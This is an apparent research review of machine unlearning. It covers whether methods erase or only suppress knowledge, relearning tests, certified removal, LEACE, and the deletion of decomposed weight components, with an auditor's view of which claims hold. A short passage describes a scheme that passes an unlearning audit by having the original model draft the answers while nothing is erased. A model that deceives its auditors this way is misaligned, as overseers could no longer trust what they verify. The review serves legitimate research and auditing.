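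| Procedure | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the other classes | 43.4 | 84.8 | 99.0 |
| Random labels for the removed class | 4.3 | 82.8 | 99.8 |
| SalUn, which selects weights by their gradients | 33.2 | 97.1 | 100 |
| SSD, which shrinks weights important for the class | 13.6 | 21.6 | 38.6 |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods only suppress the class. But the retrained model in the first row, which should be the control, recovers its score almost completely. It started from the pretrained model, which had presumably already learned what gas pumps look like. Random labels left nothing more to restore than this control did. A fair test would need a control whose pretraining also excluded the class.

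The formula has two further weaknesses. The restored values come from the original model, so a high score shows that the later layers can still use these features, but not that the unlearned model still computes them. Also, if unlearning doesn't change a feature's activity, the formula has no effect on it. A score of 0 could therefore mean that the features at that layer are gone, or that they are intact and unlearning changed a later layer. A probe at the same layer would distinguish these cases.

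### Neurons that push against the answer

As in the earlier example with three neurons, unlearning can cancel an answer's score with an opposing neuron and leave the supporting ones intact. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for this pattern in language models. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer $y$ as

$$A=h\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h}$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activity. They use "neuron" broadly, for any single number in the attention or MLP layers' activations. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one that it works against it. Erasure should shrink the positive influences, while suppression should add negative ones.

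Researchers unlearned facts about celebrities in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Under most methods, the negative influences grew more than the positive ones shrank. With the gradient difference method, the new opposing neurons were mainly in the query and key parts of the attention layers, where they could cut the connection between a person's name and the fact about that person.

Yang and colleagues then retrained the models, either on a tenth of the forgotten facts or on unrelated instructions. The table gives percentage accuracy on forgotten questions that weren't in the new training data. Before retraining, every model had answered all of these questions wrong.

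| Method | After a tenth of the facts | After unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 |

SSIUU, the paper's own method, adds a penalty to gradient difference for changing the negative influences. The questions have three options, so guessing would get about 33% right. Only the first three methods clearly exceeded this, and only after training on some of the facts. In a Qwen model, however, gradient ascent reached 63.6% after training on unrelated instructions alone. The facts concern real celebrities, so there was no control model that had never learned them.

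Their internal readout gives separate evidence of suppression. At each layer, they converted the activations directly into token probabilities and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a random wrong one. In a model without the knowledge, it should do so half the time. After gradient difference, it did so about 20% of the time in some of the later layers. A rate that far below chance means the model still had information about which answer was right. With SSIUU, the rate was close to 50%. Readouts and answer scores well below the control's are therefore a warning sign, just as high ones are.

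### Networks with readable weights

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, could look for the erased knowledge directly. They trained two-layer networks to recognize whether an input satisfies at least one of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". In these networks, the first layer's weights visibly spell out the clauses. Each clause counts as a concept, and the researchers erased it in one of three ways:

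- Gradient ascent trains the network to get the clause wrong.
- The task vector method trains a copy to know the clause better, then subtracts the change from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the original, without using examples of the clause.

They tuned the methods until the network no longer recognized the clause but still recognized the other clauses. Then they trained each network for up to 60 more epochs and counted how many it took to recognize 80% of the clause's examples. The weight change below is a cosine distance, where 0 means the clause's weights have kept their direction and 1 means they are at right angles to the old ones. The epoch counts are medians over the runs that reached 80%.

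| Method | Weight change | Training on the erased clause | Training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 or less | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.02 or less | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 epochs | No recovery |

The first two methods left the clause almost untouched in the weights, and it often came back without any examples of it. The distilled network, which never trained on the clause's examples, is close to a proper control. It took about twice as long to learn the clause.

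The clause returned through movement back towards the original weights, not through random drift. Kodama and colleagues split each change during retraining into a part that pointed towards the original weights and a part at right angles to it. For clauses erased with a task vector, at least 97% of the movement in the clause's weights pointed back. Clauses that shared variables with others recovered more easily. When retraining included no examples of the erased clause, clauses erased by gradient ascent recovered in 83% of runs if they shared variables and 46% if they didn't. This suggests that entanglement makes suppressed knowledge easier to revive as well as harder to remove cleanly. One weakness is that the recovery time counts only correct detections, so a network that outputs yes for every input would also pass the 80% mark.

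### Relearning from retained data alone

Further training can reveal differences between models that their outputs don't show. Suppose two models have both forgotten facts $a$ and $b$, and give each a score of 0. In the first model, the two facts activate separate features, while in the second they share one. If we train only the final layer until $a$ scores 1, then $b$ stays at 0 in the first model but rises to 1 in the second. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove more generally that when two models have the same outputs but different features, one training step on the final layer can make their outputs differ.

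The clearest evidence with a proper control comes from Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They trained image classifiers from scratch, made them unlearn 500 airplane images, and compared them with a classifier that had never seen those images. They chose unusual-looking airplanes because a classifier that has seen thousands of other airplanes would recognize typical ones whether or not it remembered those particular images.

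The retrained classifier recognized just under half of the 500 airplanes. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about 50%, so they appeared to have worked. The researchers then fine-tuned every classifier for ten epochs on only the retained images. The retrained classifier stayed near 50%, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% with three of the unlearning methods. The fine-tuning included none of the removed images, so the information must have survived in the weights. The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on new images instead.

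But slow relearning doesn't prove erasure. In an experiment from *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned to generate sequences from a set of rules, and fine-tuning then stopped it from using some of them. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the longer the network took to relearn the rules. This slowdown began while a linear probe could still read the rules almost perfectly. The network even relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than a network with random weights learned them, because training first had to undo the suppression. A relearning test should therefore be paired with a check of the network's internals, such as a linear probe.

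### How far the weights move, and which ones

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for properties of the weights that go with lasting removal, and found two. The first is distance. The methods that failed had moved the weights only a little from the original model, while those that resisted relearning had generally moved them further. The second is what happens on the straight line between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the edited weights $\theta_1$:

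$$\theta(s)=(1-s)\,\theta_0+s\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le s\le1$$

Accuracy collapsed partway along the line between the original and the retrained classifier. The methods that were easy to reverse had no such barrier. Distance from the original classifier predicted resistance to relearning better than the barrier did, since a method designed to create a barrier without moving far resisted relearning less well.

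One new method based on this adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the classifier on retained images. Another trains the classifier to move its weights as far from their original values as possible. Classifiers treated with either method resisted relearning much better than those treated with older methods, but they also had some of the lowest accuracies on ordinary test images.

Taken at face value, this is bad news for deleting components, since subtracting a few rank-one pieces leaves most weights where they were. But Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that which weights move matters more than how far. They tested two deletion methods on TOFU's invented authors. Selective pruning deletes neurons that are more active on forget text than on retain text. Their own method, FRP, sets single weights to zero if they matter much more for forget text.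 The table shows extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete by itself, for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Model | After unlearning | After training on retained authors | After training on retained and forgotten authors | Utility after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten authors | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
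| NPO | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Selective pruning | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| FRP | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The additional training taught the control model (first row) almost nothing about the forgotten authors, even when the data included them, so the increases in the other rows come mostly from knowledge already in those models. Both deletion methods resisted the additional training better than NPO at about the same utility. In a larger, 3-billion-parameter model, selective pruning did worse than NPO. FRP still resisted best, but its utility was only 0.56, compared with 0.66 for NPO.

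Deleting a small share of the weights can also move a model far from its original values, because deletion sets those weights to zero, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. In the smaller model, selective pruning moved the weights by 121 and FRP by 81, while gradient-based methods moved them by less than 1. FRP resisted the return of knowledge better than selective pruning, even though it moved the weights less. Chen and colleagues also devised a score for how well an edit targets the weights that matter for the forget text and spares the others. Across 30 edited models, the score's rank correlation with the amount of knowledge that returned was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. The score distinguishes deletions from fine-tuning well, but it ranks the fine-tuning methods only roughly.

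### What this means for deleted components

Chen and colleagues explain the robustness of well-aimed deletions by how gradients work, and the argument carries over to rank-one pieces. Suppose an editor has deleted $UV^\top$ from a matrix. One step of further training with step size $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_t \delta_t\,x_t^\top$$

where $x_t$ is the input to the matrix at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the gradient at its output. The change in how the matrix responds to the deleted reading direction is therefore

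$$\Delta W\,V=-\eta\sum_t \delta_t\,(x_t^\top V)$$

This is zero if none of the training text points along $V$. In the two-by-two example, the deleted numpy piece read $(1,-1)$. Training on the pandas input $(1,1)$ can't restore the response to that direction, but training on $(1,0)$ can. A component specific to the concept should therefore stay deleted during fine-tuning on unrelated text, while one that shares its reading direction with other text may come back. The argument covers only one matrix and one small training step. It doesn't apply if someone trains on the concept itself, and it doesn't rule out a backup elsewhere in the network.

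Besides the two pruning methods, researchers have run relearning tests on edits to fact-lookup layers and on two edits based on sparse autoencoders, PISCES (by Gur-Arieh and colleagues) and CRISP (by Ashuach and colleagues). Much of the removed knowledge came back after the PISCES and CRISP edits. The tests of these two methods had no control model because they used real topics, such as golf, that appear in every large model's training data. *SoK* classifies autoencoder edits and the pruning of located weights as methods intended to suppress knowledge rather than remove it.

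Deletion also can't always match retraining, however the components are chosen, because the retrained model may have features that the original lacks. Dolgova and colleagues built a toy example in which a model trained on all the data relies on an easy shortcut, while one trained without a small group of examples learns a different feature that the full model never had. Such mismatches can matter in practice. The same researchers used eight unlearning methods, none of which retrains from scratch, to remove the influence of 20% of an image classifier's training images. They then trained a new final layer to recognize flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained model and between 75.5% and 89.7% for the unlearned ones, and it tended to be lower when more of the retrained model's features were missing.

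No one has yet run the relearning test on rank-one subcomponents, but the numpy deletion would be a suitable case. The 12-block model that Vigouroux and Sharkey edited is small enough that someone could train a second copy on data without the numpy line and use it as a control. Fine-tuning the edited model on other Python code would test whether the completion returns without examples of it. Training both models on a few numpy lines would then show whether the edited model learns the completion faster than the control. The comparison would need frequent measurements, because even the control would probably learn such a short sequence within a few steps.

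## What can be guaranteed when the components are only approximately right

A relearning test covers only the training that researchers tried, whereas a mathematical guarantee would also cover attacks they hadn't thought of. Such guarantees exist for retraining, some noisy training procedures and simple readings of a model's activations, but not for deleting components from a deep network.

### Exact and certified removal

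Retraining without the forget set is exact, because the missing examples can't have influenced the new weights. A few simple models allow exact removal without retraining. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its examples, so deleting one is enough. In linear regression with squared error, one correction step gives the same weights as retraining.

For other models, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proposed a standard that allows a small, controlled error. Training involves chance, so a training algorithm $A$ produces a range of possible models from the same dataset $D$. A removal procedure $M$ gives $(\epsilon,\delta)$-certified removal of an example $x$ if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

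$$P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in T\big)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)+\delta$$

and the inequality also holds with the two probabilities swapped. Retraining achieves $\epsilon=\delta=0$. With $\epsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, any outcome is at most 2.7 times as likely after removal as after retraining, and vice versa. The same limit applies to anything that someone computes from the weights, including the result of a relearning test.

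Weights that are close to the retrained ones don't meet this standard. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which weight $i$ stays at zero unless example $i$ was in the training data. An edit that shrinks this weight to 0.001 produces a model very close to the retrained one, but the nonzero value still reveals that the example was in the training data. Certified removal therefore uses random noise to hide what the correction leaves behind. Deleting a component adds no noise, so a nearly correct deletion could leave a detectable trace of the concept.

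Their proof covers linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. Convexity and the penalty together ensure that the loss has a single lowest point, so there is one definite retrained model to aim for. The procedure moves the trained weights $w^*$ towards it in one step:

$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the removed example's share of the gradient, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The step lands close to the new minimum, and the proof gives an upper bound on the gradient left where it lands. Noise added during the original training masks this remaining gradient. The bound grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the guarantee weakens with each one.

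The loss of a deep network has no single lowest point. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that all the earlier theory it cites assumes convexity, and says that its own assumptions have not been checked for transformers. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves results for networks with only two layers.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives an unlearning guarantee that doesn't require convexity. The method limits the overall size of the weights, then fine-tunes on retained data only, limiting the size of each gradient and adding noise at every step. The noise gradually hides the influence of the forget set, and the amount needed doesn't depend on how many examples are removed.

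They tested this on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the data with $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$. On CIFAR-10, the larger network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23, compared with 18 and 30 passes for retraining. They also certified a small classifier on top of a frozen, publicly trained network, but this saved only 2 of 34 passes on the 100-class version of CIFAR.

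The noise is the main obstacle to scaling up. In one CIFAR-10 run, the weight vector started with a length of at most 20, and each step added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every weight. Across 20,000 weights, that noise has a length of about $0.25\times\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx35$, which is greater than the starting length of the weight vector. Accuracy fell almost to zero before ordinary fine-tuning restored it. Across the 28 million weights that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the same noise would have a length of about 1,300.

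### No agreed model to match

Certified removal applies to a specified list of training examples, but a concept doesn't come with such a list. To remove numpy's abbreviation, a developer might drop only the import lines, every program that imports numpy, or all text that mentions numpy, including tutorials and forum posts.

Suppose that a model retrained without the import lines still gives "np" a probability of 0.6, because "np.array" is so common in its training data, while one retrained without any mention of numpy gives 0.02. With $\epsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the edited model must give "np" a probability of at least $0.6/2.7\approx0.22$ to match the first model and at most $0.02\times2.7\approx0.054$ to match the second. No edited model can do both, and there is no mathematical way to decide which one the developer should have wanted to match.

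Even with a complete list of documents, unlearning may not match retraining, because the result also depends on the order of training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of linear models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders. They proved that if both models then unlearn the same examples by gradient ascent, their predictions eventually diverge exponentially, so at most one of them can stay close to any given retrained model.

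They found similar differences in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the dataset that had taught it to refuse harmful requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when that dataset had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The theorem concerns methods that use only gradients from the forget set, so it doesn't rule out component deletion, which also uses other text. But anyone who promises to match a retrained model should specify the order of its training data as well as the data itself.

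### What linear concept erasure guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, comes closer to component deletion because it removes a concept instead of a list of examples. *LEACE* (2023) considers readers that compute a weighted sum of the activations at one place in a network. It proves that no such linear reader can beat a constant guess exactly when the activations have the same average for every class, such as text with and without numpy. The smallest edit that achieves this is

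$$r(h)=h-S^{+}PS\,(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $S$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and $S^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

For a yes-or-no concept, $S^{+}PS$ has rank one, so we can write it as $ab^\top$. If a weight matrix $W$ comes next, it receives the edited activations and computes

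$$W\,r(h)=(W-Wab^\top)\,h+Wab^\top\mu$$

Applying LEACE just before a matrix is equivalent to subtracting a rank-one piece from the matrix and adding a constant to its output. This rank-one deletion comes with a proof, but the proof covers only linear predictors applied at that point in the network.

A single MLP layer can get around protection against linear readers. Suppose an activation is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance on numpy text, and always 0 on other text. Both averages are 0, so linear readers can extract nothing from the activation. But if one ReLU neuron receives the activation and another receives its negative, their outputs add up to 1 on numpy text and 0 elsewhere. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking all nonlinear readers without ruining the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

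He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out another gap. Equal averages overall can hide differences within groups. Suppose 80% of numpy programs are scientific, compared with 20% of other programs, and one activation has these averages after erasure:

| | Scientific programs | Other kinds of program | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With numpy | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
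| Without numpy | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The overall averages match, as LEACE requires. But anyone who knows whether a program is scientific can still detect numpy, because numpy programs score 0.6 lower among both scientific and non-scientific programs. He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the two properties are associated and the activations still carry a linear signal for the one to be kept. They also found it in chest X-rays, where the activations after LEACE could still be used to tell which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube.

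They also warn against the common check of training a linear probe for the concept on the data used to compute the edit. A fully trained probe must score at chance on that data, so the result is no evidence that the edit will work on new data.

One can apply LEACE before every block in turn, recomputing it each time. *LEACE* did this for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The loss of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing equally many random directions left it at 0.69. The damage is severe, but few concepts are as important for modeling language as parts of speech, and erasing a narrow concept could do far less damage.

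### Subtracting a piece that is slightly off

Suppose we delete a component the decomposition got almost right. Let the network's own piece be $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1, and let the recovered piece be $ur^\top$. Its reading direction $r$ also has length 1 and has cosine similarity $c$ to $v$, so

$$r=c\,v+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;w$$

for some direction $w$ at right angles to $v$. Subtracting the recovered piece from the true one leaves

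$$uv^\top-ur^\top=(1-c)\,uv^\top-\sqrt{1-c^2}\;uw^\top$$

A share $1-c$ of the response to $v$ survives, and the matrix gains a response of size $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ to $w$, which has nothing to do with the concept. Subtracting $ur^\top/c$ instead removes the response to $v$ completely but makes the side effect larger:

| Cosine $c$ | Surviving response to $v$ | New response to $w$ | New response after scaling by $1/c$ |
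|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At a cosine of $c=0.9$, deleting the component removes 90% of the response to the concept, but it also creates a side effect nearly half as strong as the original piece. An editor who tests only the concept would miss this side effect, which shrinks slowly as the match improves. At $c=0.5$, the total error in the weights is as large as if nothing had been deleted.

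These figures are for an input that points exactly along $w$. In a stream of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with an activation by about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$ of the activation's length. At $c=0.9$, the disturbance on typical text would then be only about 0.016, which would barely affect an average over ordinary text. The disturbance could still be large for a few inputs that do point along $w$, so the worst percentiles are worth checking too.

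Nobody knows $c$ for the pieces of a real language model. The reading directions in different VPD runs match with an average cosine of about 0.5, which would correspond to $c\approx\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$ if the runs' errors were independent. But the runs might share an error, in which case their directions would be closer to each other than to the true direction, and $c$ would be lower.

An error in the writing direction adds to the damage. If both estimated directions have a cosine of 0.9 with the true ones, subtraction leaves 0.19 of the original output along $v$ and adds 0.39 in a new direction.

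### Thresholds, later layers and missed copies

The calculation so far covers only one matrix, and the nonlinear layers after it can shrink or magnify the error. Suppose the piece feeds a ReLU neuron that subtracts a threshold of 1. On numpy text the piece delivers 3, so the neuron's activity is 2. After a deletion with $c=0.9$, only 0.3 arrives, which is below the threshold, so the activity drops to 0. The rest of the concept is still present, and later training that lowers the threshold could expose it again. On an unrelated input with a value of $-3$ along $w$, the edit adds about 1.3, so a neuron that should be inactive now has an activity of 0.3.

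A worst-case bound would have to multiply together the most that each later block could magnify a disturbance. If each block could at most triple it, the bound for 12 blocks would be 531,441 times the original disturbance. Such a bound could be correct but too loose to be useful for assessing the edited model.

Redundancy is worse, because it involves mechanisms the editor never found. In the earlier example, two mechanisms each add 6 to the score of "np", and its only rival scores 0. Deleting one with $c=0.9$ leaves 0.6 of the 6 points it added. Without the second mechanism, "np" would have a probability of 0.65, not far above the 0.5 that a perfect deletion would give. With the second mechanism, the probability is 0.9986, and a perfect match for the first mechanism would lower it only to 0.9975.

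### VPD against a stronger adversary

VPD trains its pieces so that those with zero importance on a text can be off, fully or partly, without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well this holds by letting an optimizer search for the most harmful masks of the unimportant pieces, over a batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
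|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 is like lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.29. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is far worse than this uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues want better figures and think they are achievable. But they argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal, because an adversary that lines up the noise from inactive components can make even a good decomposition fail. They suggest asking instead which ablations someone would realistically perform, and on which text. If those ablations are unlikely to be among the harmful combinations, it may not matter that harmful ones exist. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

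For one small deletion, I find no reason to insist on more. 

The editor knows the exact mask in advance and can measure its effects directly. The mask switches off only a few pieces and leaves the rest, including the remainder, fully on, whereas the adversary can adjust thousands of pieces at once. When Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted the numpy completion, the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

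The argument is weaker as a general justification for deleting components. The adversary had to use the same masks for all 128 texts, so it couldn't have caused this damage by exploiting noise in a single text. It may still have exploited quirks of those 128 texts, and testing the same masks on new texts would show how much of the damage depends on them.

Pieces that belong to one concept are also not a random selection. If 16 of them write the same direction, the worst side effect is 4 times that of a single piece when their errors $w$ are at right angles, and 16 times when the errors coincide. A provider that handles hundreds of removal requests would build up a large mask too, and testing each deletion separately wouldn't show their combined effect.

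Perfect robustness to masking would limit only the side effects of deleting a concept. A decomposition could withstand every permitted mask and still assign zero importance to a backup mechanism, so the concept would survive the deletion.

### Claims an auditor could accept

An auditor has to decide which claims the evidence supports. From strongest to weakest, they might be:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
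|---|---|---|
| These documents had no influence on the weights | Records of a full retraining without them | Whether other documents teach the same concept |
| The influence of these examples is within $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ | A proof, and a check that the provider followed the procedure | Anything beyond the listed examples |
| The edit rarely changes predictions on ordinary text | A large random sample of such text | Rare inputs and other kinds of text |
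| The model no longer gives the answer to these kinds of prompt | New prompts, with a control model for comparison | Knowledge that the model has but doesn't show |
| These attacks recover no more than they do from a control model | Probes, restoration and relearning tests | Other attacks and longer training |
| The concept is gone from the weights | No known method can establish this for deleted components | |

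For some models, outsiders can check a certificate. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a check that computes one gradient per retained example, but it requires a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

The claim about ordinary text is the most useful one for component deletion, because an auditor can test it without a theory of the network. If the auditor draws 100,000 tokens independently and the divergence never exceeds a chosen limit, the auditor can be 95% confident that it exceeds that limit on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 tokens of such text. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so a real audit would need many different documents.

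Evidence that a provider has changed the model's answers is much weaker. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers show how much less likely the requested data has become:

$$G=\text{average over the answer's tokens of }\big(\log p_{\text{original}}-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

A large $G$ on the forget set and a small $G$ on the retain set would be evidence of deletion. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested did well on all four criteria: this measure, forgetting, retained ability, and how hard it is to detect that the model has unlearned something.

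The remedy shows why $G$ can't prove erasure. It trains the unlearned model directly to have a large $G$ on the forget set. The original model then drafts every answer, and a filter rejects drafts whose $G$ is too high. Users get good answers and the audit succeeds, but the original weights remain in use and nothing has been erased from them.

How strong a claim needs to be depends on its purpose. *SoK* suggests that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control the output.

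### What a useful bound would contain

Suppose an editor deletes several pieces from one matrix. Let $f_{\text{edit}}$ be the edited model's output scores, $f_{\text{ideal}}$ the scores if the editor had subtracted the network's true versions of those pieces, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ the scores of the chosen retrained model. Then

$$\|f_{\text{edit}}-f_{\text{ref}}\|\;\le\;K\,\|h\|\sum_i s_i\sqrt{2(1-C_i)}\;+\;\|f_{\text{ideal}}-f_{\text{ref}}\|$$

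Here $h$ is the input to the matrix, $s_i$ is the size of piece $i$, $C_i$ is the cosine between the whole recovered piece and the true one (assuming the recovered piece has the right size), and $K$ is the most that later layers can magnify a change.

The first term covers misaligned pieces. For it to stay small, $K$ would have to describe realistic text instead of the worst possible input. The second term covers everything that better alignment can't fix, including backups the editor missed and features the retrained model would have learned instead. This term is undefined until someone specifies which documents the retrained model is trained on and in what order.

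This bound covers only the model's outputs. Two models with identical outputs can respond differently to further training, so a guarantee against relearning would also have to limit what remains in the weights or hide it with noise, as certified removal does.

Researchers can measure $C_i$ in toy networks, where they know the true pieces, but not in a language model. The second term is also unknown for a language model unless someone trains the reference model. If they had that model, they could measure the left-hand side directly on any text they chose and wouldn't need the bound.
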